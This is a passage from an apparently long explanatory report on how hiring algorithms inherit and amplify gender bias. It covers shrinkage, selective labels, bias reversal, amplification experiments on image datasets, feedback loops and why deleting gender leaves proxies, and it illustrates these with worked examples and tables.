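Developers often guard against chance patterns by adding a penalty for large weights to the training objective, which statisticians call shrinkage. In a simple version for a linear model, a feature that appears on $n$ résumés keeps a fraction $n/(n+k)$ of the weight it would otherwise have, where the developer chooses $k$. With $k = 50$, the word "women's", which appears on 48 résumés, would keep about half its weight, which helps if the weight arose by chance.

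But shrinkage also reduces the credit for real strengths that few people in the record share. Suppose half of the 800 men hold one credential, half of the 200 women hold a different one, and each credential really adds one point to performance. The men's credential appears on 400 résumés, and its weight shrinks to 0.89. The women's appears on 100, and its weight shrinks to 0.67, so women get three-quarters as much credit as men for an equally valuable credential. With ten times as many records, the weights would be 0.99 and 0.95, and the difference would hardly matter.

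This is probably the best argument for the common view that too few women in the data leads to bias against women. But it doesn't explain a negative weight on the word "women's", because shrinkage moves weights toward zero and never past it.

### Easy features and large models

What a model learns also depends on how easily it can recognize a feature. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, using images in two classes. They turned some images into negatives and controlled how strongly negatives were associated with one class. Networks relied heavily on this clue early in training when negatives were easier to recognize than the class. When the class was easier to recognize, they relied on the clue less than its association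 with the class justified.

A first name or a single word in a résumé is often enough to reveal gender, while skill at a job usually has to be inferred from several details. If Hall and colleagues' findings about images also apply to résumés, which they did not test, hiring is the kind of task in which a model would use gender first. They also found that very small networks relied on the easier clue, probably because they couldn't extract much else, and that very large ones could rely on it too.

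A correlation between a feature and the label in the training data is spurious if the two have no causal connection. In 2020, there was good evidence that large networks were especially prone to relying on such correlations. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person was blond. Gender was the spurious feature because it was correlated with blond hair in the photographs. The researchers divided the people by gender and hair color and gave each of the four groups equal total weight in training. The smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the group where its error rate was highest. The largest networks made no mistakes on the training photographs, but on new ones they misclassified more than 60 percent of blond men, the group where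 their error rate was highest.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorization. A large network can store the few blond men in the training data as individual exceptions and use gender for everyone else. It then labels every training photograph correctly, but it uses gender to label a new blond man because he is not among the stored exceptions. A small network can't store the exceptions, so it has to learn what blond hair looks like.

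In simulations with 3,000 examples, making the model larger did harm only when the majority group was large enough and the spurious features were informative enough compared with the real ones. The harm disappeared when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise. That replacement is easy in a simulation because the researchers know which features are spurious. For large networks, discarding most of the majority's examples worked much better than giving the minority's examples more weight.

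In later work, the link between model size and performance varied by task. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text. The models had been trained on huge collections of web data and were not retrained for the test. On the blond-hair task, larger models tended to do better for their worst-served group, with a rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would mean the rankings by size and performance matched perfectly). On a harder task with two spurious features at once, the correlation was 0.05, which is close to zero.

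Larger models often have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did worse on the blond-hair task in 16 of 26 comparisons, though by only about half a percentage point on average. On the harder task, it did worse in almost exactly half. The amount and quality of training data predicted performance better than model size did. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection got 78.7 percent right for the worst-served group on the harder task, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Other differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but comparisons that varied only the data showed a difference in the same direction.

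An employer therefore has little reason to expect a larger model to solve the problem or make it worse. However, all these experiments used images, where someone can check a label such as "blond" by looking at the photograph. In hiring, the labels are past decisions, which may be wrong.

### Outcomes exist only for the people a company hired

Researchers call the lack of performance data on rejected applicants the selective labels problem. It also occurs in fields such as lending, medical testing and policing. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that when biased managers chose whom to hire, a model trained on the performance of the people hired can favor the group the managers were biased against.

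Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equally good résumés apply to a company. A manager interviews them all and rates them from 0 to 10. The ratings are spread evenly over that range in both groups and match later performance exactly, but nobody records them. The manager hires every man who rates above 5 and every woman who rates above 8. The company ends up with 50 men, whose performance averages 7.5, and 20 women, whose performance averages 9. If a model can tell men from women, its predictions depend on which label the developer chooses:

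| What the model predicts | Training data | Prediction for men | Prediction for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hired the person | All applicants | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Performance, with rejected applicants counted as 0 | All applicants | 3.75 | 1.80 |
| Performance | Hires only | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The true average is 5 for both groups. A model learns the manager's bias if it predicts the manager's decisions or counts every rejected applicant as a failure. A model trained on the performance of the people hired favors women, because the manager hired only the best women. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they prove that in their setting a harsher manager makes such a model more favorable to the group the manager disfavors. Its predictions are less accurate as a result. In the example, it overrates the average man by 2.5 points and the average woman by 4.

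They checked the result with New York police records of stops and searches from 2008 to 2013. They discarded some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on what the searches found rated fewer African Americans as high-risk, while a model trained on the decision to search rated more of them as high-risk.

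Bias reversal depends on several conditions. The manager must know something relevant that the data leave out, such as how an interview went. The manager's bias must also consist of holding one group to a higher bar. Rambachan and Roth caution that a manager who relies on stereotypes, or who judges one group less reliably, may produce a different result. Finally, the company must measure performance fairly, which is the most doubtful condition in hiring. If supervisors in the example marked women down by two points, the women's average would fall from 9 to 7, below the men's 7.5, and the model would favor men again.

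It is unclear how often these conditions hold at real employers. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers for the claim that developers of hiring software commonly use the human decision as the label. When they do, "bias in, bias out" is correct.

Selective labels also make it hard to test whether a new model is better than the old process. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) uses a company's records to study résumé screening. The records include every applicant's demographics, but show offer decisions only for applicants the company interviewed. If an algorithm would have picked someone the company never interviewed, the records have no outcome to judge that pick by.

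One remedy is to interview some applicants whose scores from the model are low or uncertain, and learn from the results. Otherwise, a model that wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant never receives the evidence that would correct it. Chouldechova and Roth call this the need to explore, and they ask whether one group would bear more of the burden. In hiring, the burden is mainly the employer's time and some interviews that don't lead to a hire.

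### How Barocas and Selbst explain inherited prejudice

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014; published in the California Law Review in 2016) is a widely read general account of these problems. It argues that data mining, the search for useful patterns in large sets of records, can discriminate without anyone intending it. In their testimony to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst go through the process step by step and identify a way for prejudice to enter at each step.

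The first step is to choose the label. Some labels exclude more women than others, and Barocas and Selbst argue that employers can avoid these effects only if they consider them from the start.

The computer then learns from examples, which may carry biased labels or be a poor sample of the people who could do the job. Barocas and Selbst give two reasons besides past rejections why a protected group might be missing from the records. The employer may have recruited elsewhere, or the group may have had less access to the technology that generates the records. The penalty from training on current staff is a special case that is easy to overlook, because it comes from comparing the staff with the pool and can arise even when the staff are a fair sample of the applicants and the pool is a fair sample of the public.

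The next step is to choose the features, which may be too coarse. Employers often weigh the reputation of an applicant's university heavily, although it may say little about job skills. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often, so an employer that relies on reputation will overlook capable people from these groups more often. More detailed information would help, but it costs money, unlike a university's name. Some companies have used new sources of data to find skilled people whom others overlooked.

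A model can also discriminate through proxies that accurately predict what the employer wants to know, such as commuting distance in the Evolv example. Barocas and Selbst call such models "too good", because they accurately reflect an unequal world, and describe others, such as those built on faulty data, as "not good enough". A model trained on biased labels is a mixture of the two, because it may predict managers' decisions very accurately but the quality of applicants badly.

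An employer could also exploit this deliberately, by looking for obscure proxies that conceal intentional discrimination. Barocas and Selbst worry less about this. Intentional discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer gains little by concealing it this way, while unintentional discrimination is probably much more common and easier to overlook. They also think data mining has some potential to reduce discrimination, since it can replace hunches with evidence and leave less room for individual bias.

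Barocas and Selbst's account covers more ground than the mathematical work but is less exact. It lists ways discrimination can enter, but it doesn't show how to calculate how much each one contributes or whether two of them might cancel out. Bias reversal, for instance, is hard to see without a formal model. However, Rambachan and Roth's proof assumes a fair measure of performance, and Barocas and Selbst explain why employers may not have one.

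### Working backward from a record to its cause

Barocas and Selbst write that there is frequently no obvious way to correct a record distorted by past discrimination before training a model on it. The biased-labels example helps to explain why. The company hired 90 men and 10 women from applicants assumed to be equally good. A different company might have hired the same people from a pool in which the men were better qualified. The two records could be identical, in which case both models would give the word "women's" a weight of −0.55, but only the first company's model would be copying a mistake.

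*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, formally models such mistakes. It starts with the labels that a fair process would have produced, then changes some of the positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative ones. One of its examples is a résumé scorer trained on a biased manager's past scores. Anyone who knows what share of the deserving women the manager wrongly rejected can estimate how many deserved the job, but the hiring record doesn't contain that share. If it was half, the 10 women whom the company hired imply that 20 deserved the job. If it was a third, they imply 15.

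Chouldechova and Roth conclude that any correction has to rest on explicit assumptions about how the bias arose. They add that the drawbacks of a correction are easier to see than its benefits. A corrected model will agree with the old decisions less often, so it will look less accurate when tested against them. Whether it is better depends on the disputed question of whether those decisions were wrong.

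For the same reason, we can't tell from the penalty on "women's" in Amazon's tool what caused it. We can show from theory that a male majority isn't always enough to produce a penalty, but not how large the effect is at a real company. For example, the weight of −0.78 for training on current staff depends on the invented figure of 1 percent for men who use the word. If 5 percent did, the weight would be −0.45.

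## Experiments on amplification: when the output is more skewed than the data

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output links a group with an outcome more strongly than its training data do. A hiring model that amplifies bias, if trained on the decisions of managers who favored men, would favor men even more than those managers did. This can happen without any error in the data or the programming.

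### Two ways a gap can grow

Suppose 70 percent of the people in a set of cooking photographs are women, and a program has to state the gender of cooks whose photographs give no clue. If it always guesses "woman", it will be right 70 percent of the time. If it guesses "woman" for a random 70 percent of the photographs and "man" for the rest, its output will match the data, but it will be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Because training favors accuracy, the program labels all of these cooks as women, even though women make up only 70 percent of the people in the data.

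The same thing can happen when an employer ranks applicants. In the earlier example of biased labels, the company hired 90 of 800 men and 10 of 200 women. A model that could detect only gender would give every man a score of 0.1125 and every woman 0.05. If the company hired the 100 applicants with the highest scores, all 100 would be men. A model with more information about each applicant would rank some women above some men, so the skew would increase by less.

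A strict cut-off can also widen a gap. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but women's scores average 0.2 standard deviations lower. The impact ratio then depends on how many people the employer wants:

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 0.74 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.58 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the ratio falls because the far end of a bell curve thins out quickly, so a small shift in the average removes a large share of the people there. The ratio drops below the four-fifths threshold once fewer than about 36 percent of men pass the cut-off. Amazon wanted its tool to pick the best five of 100 résumés, which is selective enough for even a slight difference in average scores to matter.

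### The cooking experiment

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured amplification using two sets of photographs. One, imSitu, had about 60,000 usable images of people doing 212 activities. The other, COCO, had images containing 66 kinds of object, and the researchers took the gender of the people in them from the captions. Their models predicted gender together with the activity or the objects.

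For each activity, they calculated a bias score, which is one gender's share of the people shown doing it:

$$b(\text{cooking}, \text{woman}) = \frac{\text{cooking images with a woman}}{\text{cooking images with a woman or a man}}$$

They calculated this score from the training labels ($b^*$) and from the model's predictions on new images ($\tilde{b}$). For each activity, they took the gender that was in the majority in training and subtracted its $b^*$ from its $\tilde{b}$. Amplification is the average of these differences over all activities.

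Women made up 67 percent of the cooks in the training data and 84 percent of the cooks in the model's predictions. If the whole increase came from guessing "woman" whenever the image was unclear, about half of the images would have to be unclear. The majority gender's share grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points across all activities and 3.6 points across objects. Only 46 percent of activities and 66 percent of objects showed any amplification, and it was stronger where the data were already lopsided.

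Zhao and colleagues then corrected the predictions without retraining the model. Their program predicted labels for all the test images together and checked each activity's gender ratio. Where the ratio was more than five points from the training ratio, the program made the over-predicted gender slightly harder to choose and predicted again, for up to 100 rounds. This reduced amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and 47.5 percent for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose from 16 to 20 percent, still well below the 33 percent in the training data.

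*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that even a perfect correction of this kind would reduce bias only to the level already in the training set. For the company that hired 90 men and 10 women from equally good applicants, it would bring women's share of the model's selections back to 10 percent.

### Which prediction is skewed?

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalyzed the COCO predictions and found that much of the measured amplification arose because the model labeled 75.6 percent of images as showing a man, when the true figure was 71.2 percent. When they moved the cut-off for "man" until the two figures matched, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction by Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 0.021.

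The original score also does not account for how common each gender is overall. Men appeared in 56 percent of the images with ovens, so the score classified ovens as associated with men. But men appeared in about 71 percent of all images, so ovens were actually associated with women. When the model exaggerated this association, the score showed a reduction in bias.

Another problem is that the score combines two kinds of error. The share of men in images with keyboards rose from 70 percent in the data to 83 percent in the predictions. The model could have caused this rise by wrongly predicting keyboards in images of men, or by wrongly predicting men in images with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it wrongly predicted men, and that it predicted too few keyboards in images of men.

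Their own measure separates the two directions. A hiring model normally predicts an outcome and not a gender, so only the effect of gender on the outcome matters here. With two groups and one favorable outcome that more men than women receive, the measure reduces to

$$\text{amplification} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\hat{m} - \hat{w}) - (m - w)\big],$$

where $m$ and $w$ are the shares of men and women with the favorable label, and $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{w}$ are the shares to whom the model assigns it. In the example where the company ends up hiring 100 men, the gap between the groups grows from 6.25 to 12.5 points, so amplification is about 3.1 points.

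Wang and Russakovsky found no clear amplification in the direction that matters for hiring when they trained a new network on COCO. The result was 0.0009, with a margin of error of 0.0017. Most of the objects are rare, which keeps the numbers small. When they covered the people in the images, the result became negative, meaning the output was less skewed than the data. The best-known evidence of amplification therefore comes largely from models that had to guess gender, which hiring models don't usually do.

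The directional measure has a drawback for hiring because it uses differences between rates rather than ratios. In the table of cut-offs above, the gap between men and women shrinks from 7.9 points in the first row to 1.7 points in the third, while the impact ratio worsens from 0.84 to 0.65. An auditor who looked only at the difference would conclude the stricter cut-off was fairer.

The results also vary by chance. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network five times each on photographs of celebrities, and the differences in amplification between the types were too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. The same kind of variation could make a single test of a hiring model misleading. Wang and Russakovsky also surveyed 48 recent fairness papers, and 25 of them reported a fairness measure without error bars.

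### Balancing the data did not stop it

An obvious remedy for amplification is to train on equal numbers of men and women for each label. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried this with models that predicted only objects or activities. To measure amplification, they trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the first model's output. If the output listed a plate, for example, the second program might guess "woman", because plates appeared more often in images of women.

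The true labels also reveal something about gender, so the researchers needed a baseline. They randomly changed true labels until these were as inaccurate as the model's output, and measured how well a program could guess gender from them. The difference between the two success rates is the amplification:

| Training data | Guessed from model output | Guessed from equally inaccurate labels | Amplification |
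|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |

Balancing made the output somewhat less revealing of gender, but it did the same to the labels, so amplification hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were using details that nobody had labeled, so nobody could balance them. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may use them as a sign of cooking. Children also appear more often with women, so the model predicts cooking too often for women. In a hiring record, the equivalent might be a hobby that is more common among men and among people who were hired.

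This is good evidence that equal numbers are not enough, but the size of the effect is less certain. Part of the difference may arise because the second program received yes-or-no labels for the data but finely graded scores for the model, which carry more information. An output can also reveal gender without favoring either one, so these percentages can't be translated into selection rates. *DPA* (2024) proposes a newer measure that keeps the guessing program but separates the two directions, as Wang and Russakovsky do.

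The correction from the cooking experiment did not reduce amplification on COCO by the guessing measure, which went from 12.9 to 13.2 points. Wang and colleagues had more success with a different method. They trained a second model to predict gender from the first model's internal calculations, and penalized the first model whenever the prediction was correct. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while accuracy fell by one to two points.

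### When amplification appears

Hall and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments, using photographic negatives to stand in for one of the two groups. In one version, negatives made up 80 percent of the images in one class and 20 percent in the other. The researchers then changed one condition at a time, usually averaged the results over 20 networks, and used the directional measure.

| What they varied | Effect on amplification |
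|---|---|
| Strength of the link between group and class | None without a link; generally larger as the link grew, until the group almost gave the class away |
| Capacity of the network (its depth, width and shrinkage) | Smallest at a middling capacity, larger above and below it |
| Amount of training data | Largest at intermediate amounts, smaller with very little or a great deal |
| Overconfidence | Rose together with amplification in larger networks, but the reverse in small ones |
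| Length of training | Largest early on, then declining as accuracy improved, with a slight rise near the end |

Networks tend to learn easy features first, which may explain the early amplification. Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by blending two photographs, one that determined the class and one that determined the group, and controlling how visible each was. The networks reduced the skew when the group photograph was faint, and increasingly amplified it once the group photograph was more visible than the class photograph. Hiring probably produces amplification, because gender is usually easier to recognize than skill.

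Accuracy does not reliably predict amplification. Within the range tested, deeper and wider networks were always more accurate, but beyond a certain size they also amplified more. The shrinkage that gave the lowest amplification was almost three times the shrinkage that gave the best accuracy. A developer needs records of each person's group to search for a good compromise. Networks trained on very little data had low amplification, but Hall and colleagues think this was because they had mostly learned chance patterns and missed the real link between group and class.

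### Explanations from theory

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) defines amplification as the difference between how often a model predicts an outcome and how often the outcome occurs, without reference to groups. It distinguishes amplification that a developer can remove without making the model less accurate from amplification that only a less accurate model would avoid.

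The unavoidable kind of amplification is a more general version of the cooking example. Suppose 75 percent of cases are positive and the model has one bell-shaped feature. If the feature's average differs between positive and negative cases by two standard deviations, the most accurate rule predicts "positive" 79 percent of the time. If the averages differ by only half a standard deviation, it predicts "positive" 99 percent of the time. When the features are less informative about an individual, the best guess depends more on which outcome is more common.

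Most job applicants are rejected, so a model trained on past hiring decisions might recommend almost nobody with a cut-off of 0.5. An employer would then lower the cut-off or take a fixed number of applicants from the top of the ranking. Either change controls how many people are recommended without controlling how many of them are women.

The avoidable kind of amplification comes from giving too much weight to many weak features, meaning features that are only slightly informative. Gradient descent, a common training method, does this when it has little data. The excess weights add up if most of the weak features point toward the same outcome, but roughly cancel out if the features are evenly divided between the two outcomes. Leino and colleagues built an artificial data set in which half of the cases were positive and 1,000 weak features all pointed toward "positive". The model predicted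 "positive" about 74 percent of the time.

Removing weak features often helped. On prostate cancer data, it cut the excess from 47 to 10 percentage points and raised accuracy from 53 to 90 percent. Weak features could also have amplified bias in Amazon's tool, which used many terms and had little data on each. If most of the weakly informative terms were more common on men's résumés, their exaggerated weights could together have lowered women's scores. However, Leino and colleagues did not study gender gaps, and nobody outside Amazon has the weights.

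Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use "amplification" differently, to describe a change in the gap between two groups' error rates. They compare the gap from one model trained on both groups with the gap from separate models for each. If separate models had errors of 4 and 5, and a joint model had errors of 3 and 6, the gap would grow from 1 to 3, so amplification would be 3 divided by 1, or 3.

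They prove formulas for these errors in a simplified kind of network and show that a model trained on both groups together can amplify the gap even when the groups are equally large and there are no spurious correlations. Amplification was worst in models with many parameters when the number of features was close to the number of training examples. Strong shrinkage or stopping training early prevented it. In other conditions, training the groups together narrowed the gap. The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped features, and the words on a résumé don't fit that assumption. A larger error for women also doesn't necessarily mean lower scores for them. The results support the claim that balanced data can still produce a model that makes larger errors for one group, but they are weaker evidence about who gets hired.

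### Comparing the output with the right data

Some reported amplification comes from comparing a model's output with training data that isn't comparable. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared the gender ratios with those in the training images whose captions named the same occupations. The generated images were 12.6 points more skewed on average.

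Some of the training captions stated gender, though, while the researchers' prompts never did. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics stated the gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. For engineers, women appeared in 25 percent of all the training images, but in only 10 percent of those whose captions didn't mention gender. Women also appeared in 10 percent of the generated images of engineers.

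When Seshadri and colleagues excluded captions that mentioned gender and selected the remaining ones most similar to their prompts, the average amplification fell to 4.4 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.7 points. The mismatch between prompts and captions therefore explains most of the measured amplification, but not all of it. A similar mismatch can occur in hiring. If women are 10 percent of the candidates a model recommends for a senior post but 25 percent of all the company's recorded hires, the model may not have amplified the skew, because women may also have been 10 percent of past senior hires.

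### What carries over from images to applicants

The arithmetic of cut-offs applies to any score, whether it comes from an image or a résumé. The amounts of amplification measured on images don't carry over to résumés, because they depend on how clear the images were, which models the researchers used and how they measured it. Classifiers that guess people's occupations from short biographies, a task closer to hiring, can also compound an existing gender imbalance.

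*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines the automated scoring of work by students learning English, a task closer to résumé screening. It shows that a model can amplify a gap in its data only by making errors. In hiring, this would mean wrongly passing more men and wrongly failing more women.

In hiring, however, an "error" is a disagreement with the label, which may itself be biased. A model that exactly reproduced the decisions of the company that hired 11.25 percent of men and 5 percent of women would have zero amplification but an impact ratio of 0.44. Wang and Russakovsky warn against using amplification to judge fairness in such settings. They give the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which showed almost no amplification but had very different false alarm rates for two racial groups.

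Researchers still can't reliably predict amplification from the training data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a developer who wants an image generator to show women in a profession at the rate in official labor statistics. Training it on images with that proportion of women is not enough, and they know of no training method that produces that rate. They also note that Hall and colleagues studied only simple classifiers, and that each stage of training a language model could strengthen or weaken a bias in its own way.

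### When outputs become training data

If an employer retrains its model on the people the model helped to choose, any amplification enters the new training data. In the example where the company used its model to hire 100 men, about one of them would have the word "women's" on his résumé, compared with 47 of the 900 rejected applicants. A model trained only on that round would give the word a weight of about −1.65, three times the original weight of −0.55.

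*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) tested how much amplification grows when a model's predictions are added to its training data. The first model was trained on 20,000 imSitu images. Each round then added 5,000 more, some labeled by people and the rest by the latest model. For activities in which about 70 percent of the people were women, the first model predicted women 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and to 95 percent when it supplied half. For activities dominated by men, the predictions became more skewed toward men.

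Feedback does not always run away. In another experiment, half of the images showed dogs, and the share of images that the model labeled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. That model's predictions had roughly the same mix as its training data from the start. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, under certain assumptions, the total amplification can't exceed

$$\frac{m + k}{m} \times \delta,$$

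where $\delta$ is the most that a single round of training can add, and each round brings $m$ new labels from people and $k$ from the model. If one round adds at most two points, the limit is ten points when the model supplies four-fifths of the new labels and four points when it supplies half. For imSitu, where the first round added 20 points, the formula gives no useful limit.

The result assumes that new images keep coming from the same source, but a company that hires few women may attract fewer female applicants. It also assumes that the model doesn't influence the people who label the data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. If recruiters do the same with gender, their decisions will enter the records as human judgments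 but reflect the model's skew. An employer could reduce this problem by having recruiters assess some applicants without seeing the model's scores.

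## What deleting gender does in theory

Fairness through unawareness means withholding gender from a hiring model, both when it learns from old records and when it scores new applicants. Two applicants whose résumés differ only in the gender entry therefore get the same score. An employer can explain the policy in one sentence and check it by reading the list of inputs. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call this the default fairness method in machine learning, but warn about proxies such as an applicant's college or hometown.

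Unlike in the handwritten program at St George's, deleting gender from a trained model's data also changes the weights on the other inputs, because training sets those weights without gender to account for part of the pattern.

### How part of a bonus survives

Imagine that past raters scored applicants on quality but gave every man a bonus of $g$ points:

$$\text{past score} = \text{quality} + g \times \text{man},$$

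where "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women. A linear model trained with gender gives it a weight of $g$, and the other features get credit only for quality. If the developer deletes gender, the bonus is still in the past scores, and training shifts the other weights to account for as much of it as they can. The model then predicts

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated quality} + g \times \hat{p},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the best linear estimate, from the remaining features, of whether the applicant is a man. The model doesn't calculate $\hat{p}$ as a separate step, and the developer may not know it is there. It is part of what the new weights add up to. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

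Men have a higher $\hat{p}$ than women on average, so they keep some of the bonus. The share of the gap that survives is

$$\frac{\text{surviving gap}}{g} = \text{average } \hat{p} \text{ for men} - \text{average } \hat{p} \text{ for women} = R^2.$$

R-squared is the proportion of the variation in gender that the other features account for. It is 0 if they reveal nothing about gender and 1 if they reveal it exactly. (The difference between the two averages is the covariance of $\hat{p}$ with gender, divided by the variance of gender. Under least squares, that covariance equals the variance of $\hat{p}$, and dividing it by the variance of gender gives R-squared.)

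Take equal numbers of men and women and a bonus of 1 point. The word "rugby" appears on 30 percent of men's résumés and 5 percent of women's, has nothing to do with quality, and is the only clue to gender. An applicant who mentions rugby is a man with probability 0.30/0.35, or 0.857. For an applicant who doesn't, the probability is 0.70/1.65, or 0.424. The word therefore earns 0.43 points in the model without gender, when it would have earned nothing in a model with gender. The average gap between men and women is

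$$0.43 \times (0.30 - 0.05) \approx 0.11 \text{ points},$$

so about 11 percent of the original gap survives.

Deleting gender greatly narrows the gap in selection rates in this example. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point in both groups, and the model measures quality perfectly, an employer that takes the top tenth of applicants would select 17.4 percent of men and 2.6 percent of women using the model with gender, an impact ratio of 0.15. Without gender, it would select 11.1 percent of men and 8.9 percent of women, which raises the ratio to 0.80, the four-fifths threshold.

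### Weak proxies add up

A résumé usually contains many clues, most of them weaker than "rugby". If a word is 1.5 times as common among men as among women, finding it on a résumé moves the odds from even to 1.5 to 1, a 60 percent chance that the applicant is a man. Ten such words multiply the odds ten times, provided that they occur independently of one another within each gender:

$$1.5^{10} \approx 57.7, \qquad \frac{57.7}{58.7} \approx 98\%.$$

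Few résumés are so one-sided. If seven words lean male and three lean female by the same factor, the probability that the writer is a man is 84 percent. Some words also tend to appear together. Someone who writes "rugby" is more likely to write "scrum-half", so the second word adds less information than it counts for in the calculation.

For the employer's whole pool of applicants, what matters is R-squared. Say that each word in the model's vocabulary appears on 30 percent of one gender's résumés and 20 percent of the other's, again independently, and that the model has unlimited records to learn from:

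| Words in the vocabulary | Share of the gap that survives deletion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 93% |

With a thousand words, deleting gender removes almost none of the gap. Deleting ten of the words as well lowers the surviving share by less than a tenth of a percentage point once the developer retrains the model. Edits to single terms, like Amazon's, have the same weakness. A real model is trained on limited records, usually with some shrinkage, so it would not learn a thousand small weights this well, and less of the gap would survive.

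*Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook, makes the same point about features that are each weakly correlated with a protected attribute but together predict it accurately. It concludes that removing every proxy is usually not viable, partly because developers can't always anticipate which combinations a model will use.

### Redundant encodings

Computer scientists call this kind of information a redundant encoding. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, list it in a "catalog of evils" that a fair system should prevent. They describe replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice, which they call a successful attack on "fairness through blindness". For example, deleting a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that he is gay, because an informal study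 had found that the sexual preferences of his male friends could reveal it. They add that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, express the extreme case in one line. If some calculation $h$ recovers gender exactly from the other features $x$, then any model $f$ that uses gender has a twin that doesn't:

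$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(x, h(x)).$$

The twin gives everyone the same score as the original model. It meets the formal requirement of not taking gender as an input, but Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be just as legally suspect as the original. They think a model is unlikely to recover gender exactly from the remaining data, but that it commonly recovers gender in part.

Features that encode gender can also disadvantage men. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that recommends promotions without considering sex but penalizes employees who take more paternity leave.

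*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls fairness through unawareness "ineffective" because of redundant encodings. This is right when the other features predict gender almost perfectly, but too strong in general. In the rugby example, deleting gender removed 89 percent of the gap. Whether it removes 89 percent or 7 percent at a particular employer depends on how well the remaining features predict gender. The employer can measure this if it knows the gender of enough past applicants.

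### When deletion is enough, and when it does harm

Deletion solves the problem completely if no proxies remain, because R-squared is then zero. The bonus becomes part of the constant added to everyone's total, so it no longer affects the ranking. A short test that men and women answer in much the same way might come close to having no proxies, but an ordinary résumé won't.

Deletion is also enough, in a weaker sense, if gender adds no information about the label once the other features are known. A model trained on such a record would give gender a weight of zero anyway, so deleting it only prevents the model from learning a chance pattern. The record may still be unfair. If managers marked down men and women alike for mentioning softball, gender would add nothing to a model that already used the word, and the model would copy the penalty in full.

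Most résumé screening probably falls between these cases, with labels that favor one gender and proxies that imperfectly reveal an applicant's gender. In that situation, deleting gender from the data narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

It can also make things worse if a feature means different things for men and women. Consider 100 men and 100 women whose job performance the employer measures fairly. Ten of the men and 40 of the women have taken a year away from work. Men who took a break perform at 3 on average, perhaps because many of them had been dismissed from a job. Everyone else averages 5, including the women who took a break, most of whom were on parental leave. A model without gender has to make one prediction for everyone with a break:

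$$\frac{10 \times 3 + 40 \times 5}{50} = 4.6$$

| | True average | Predicted with gender | Predicted without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a break | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Men with a break | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Women without a break | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Women with a break | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| All men | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.96 |
| All women | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.84 |

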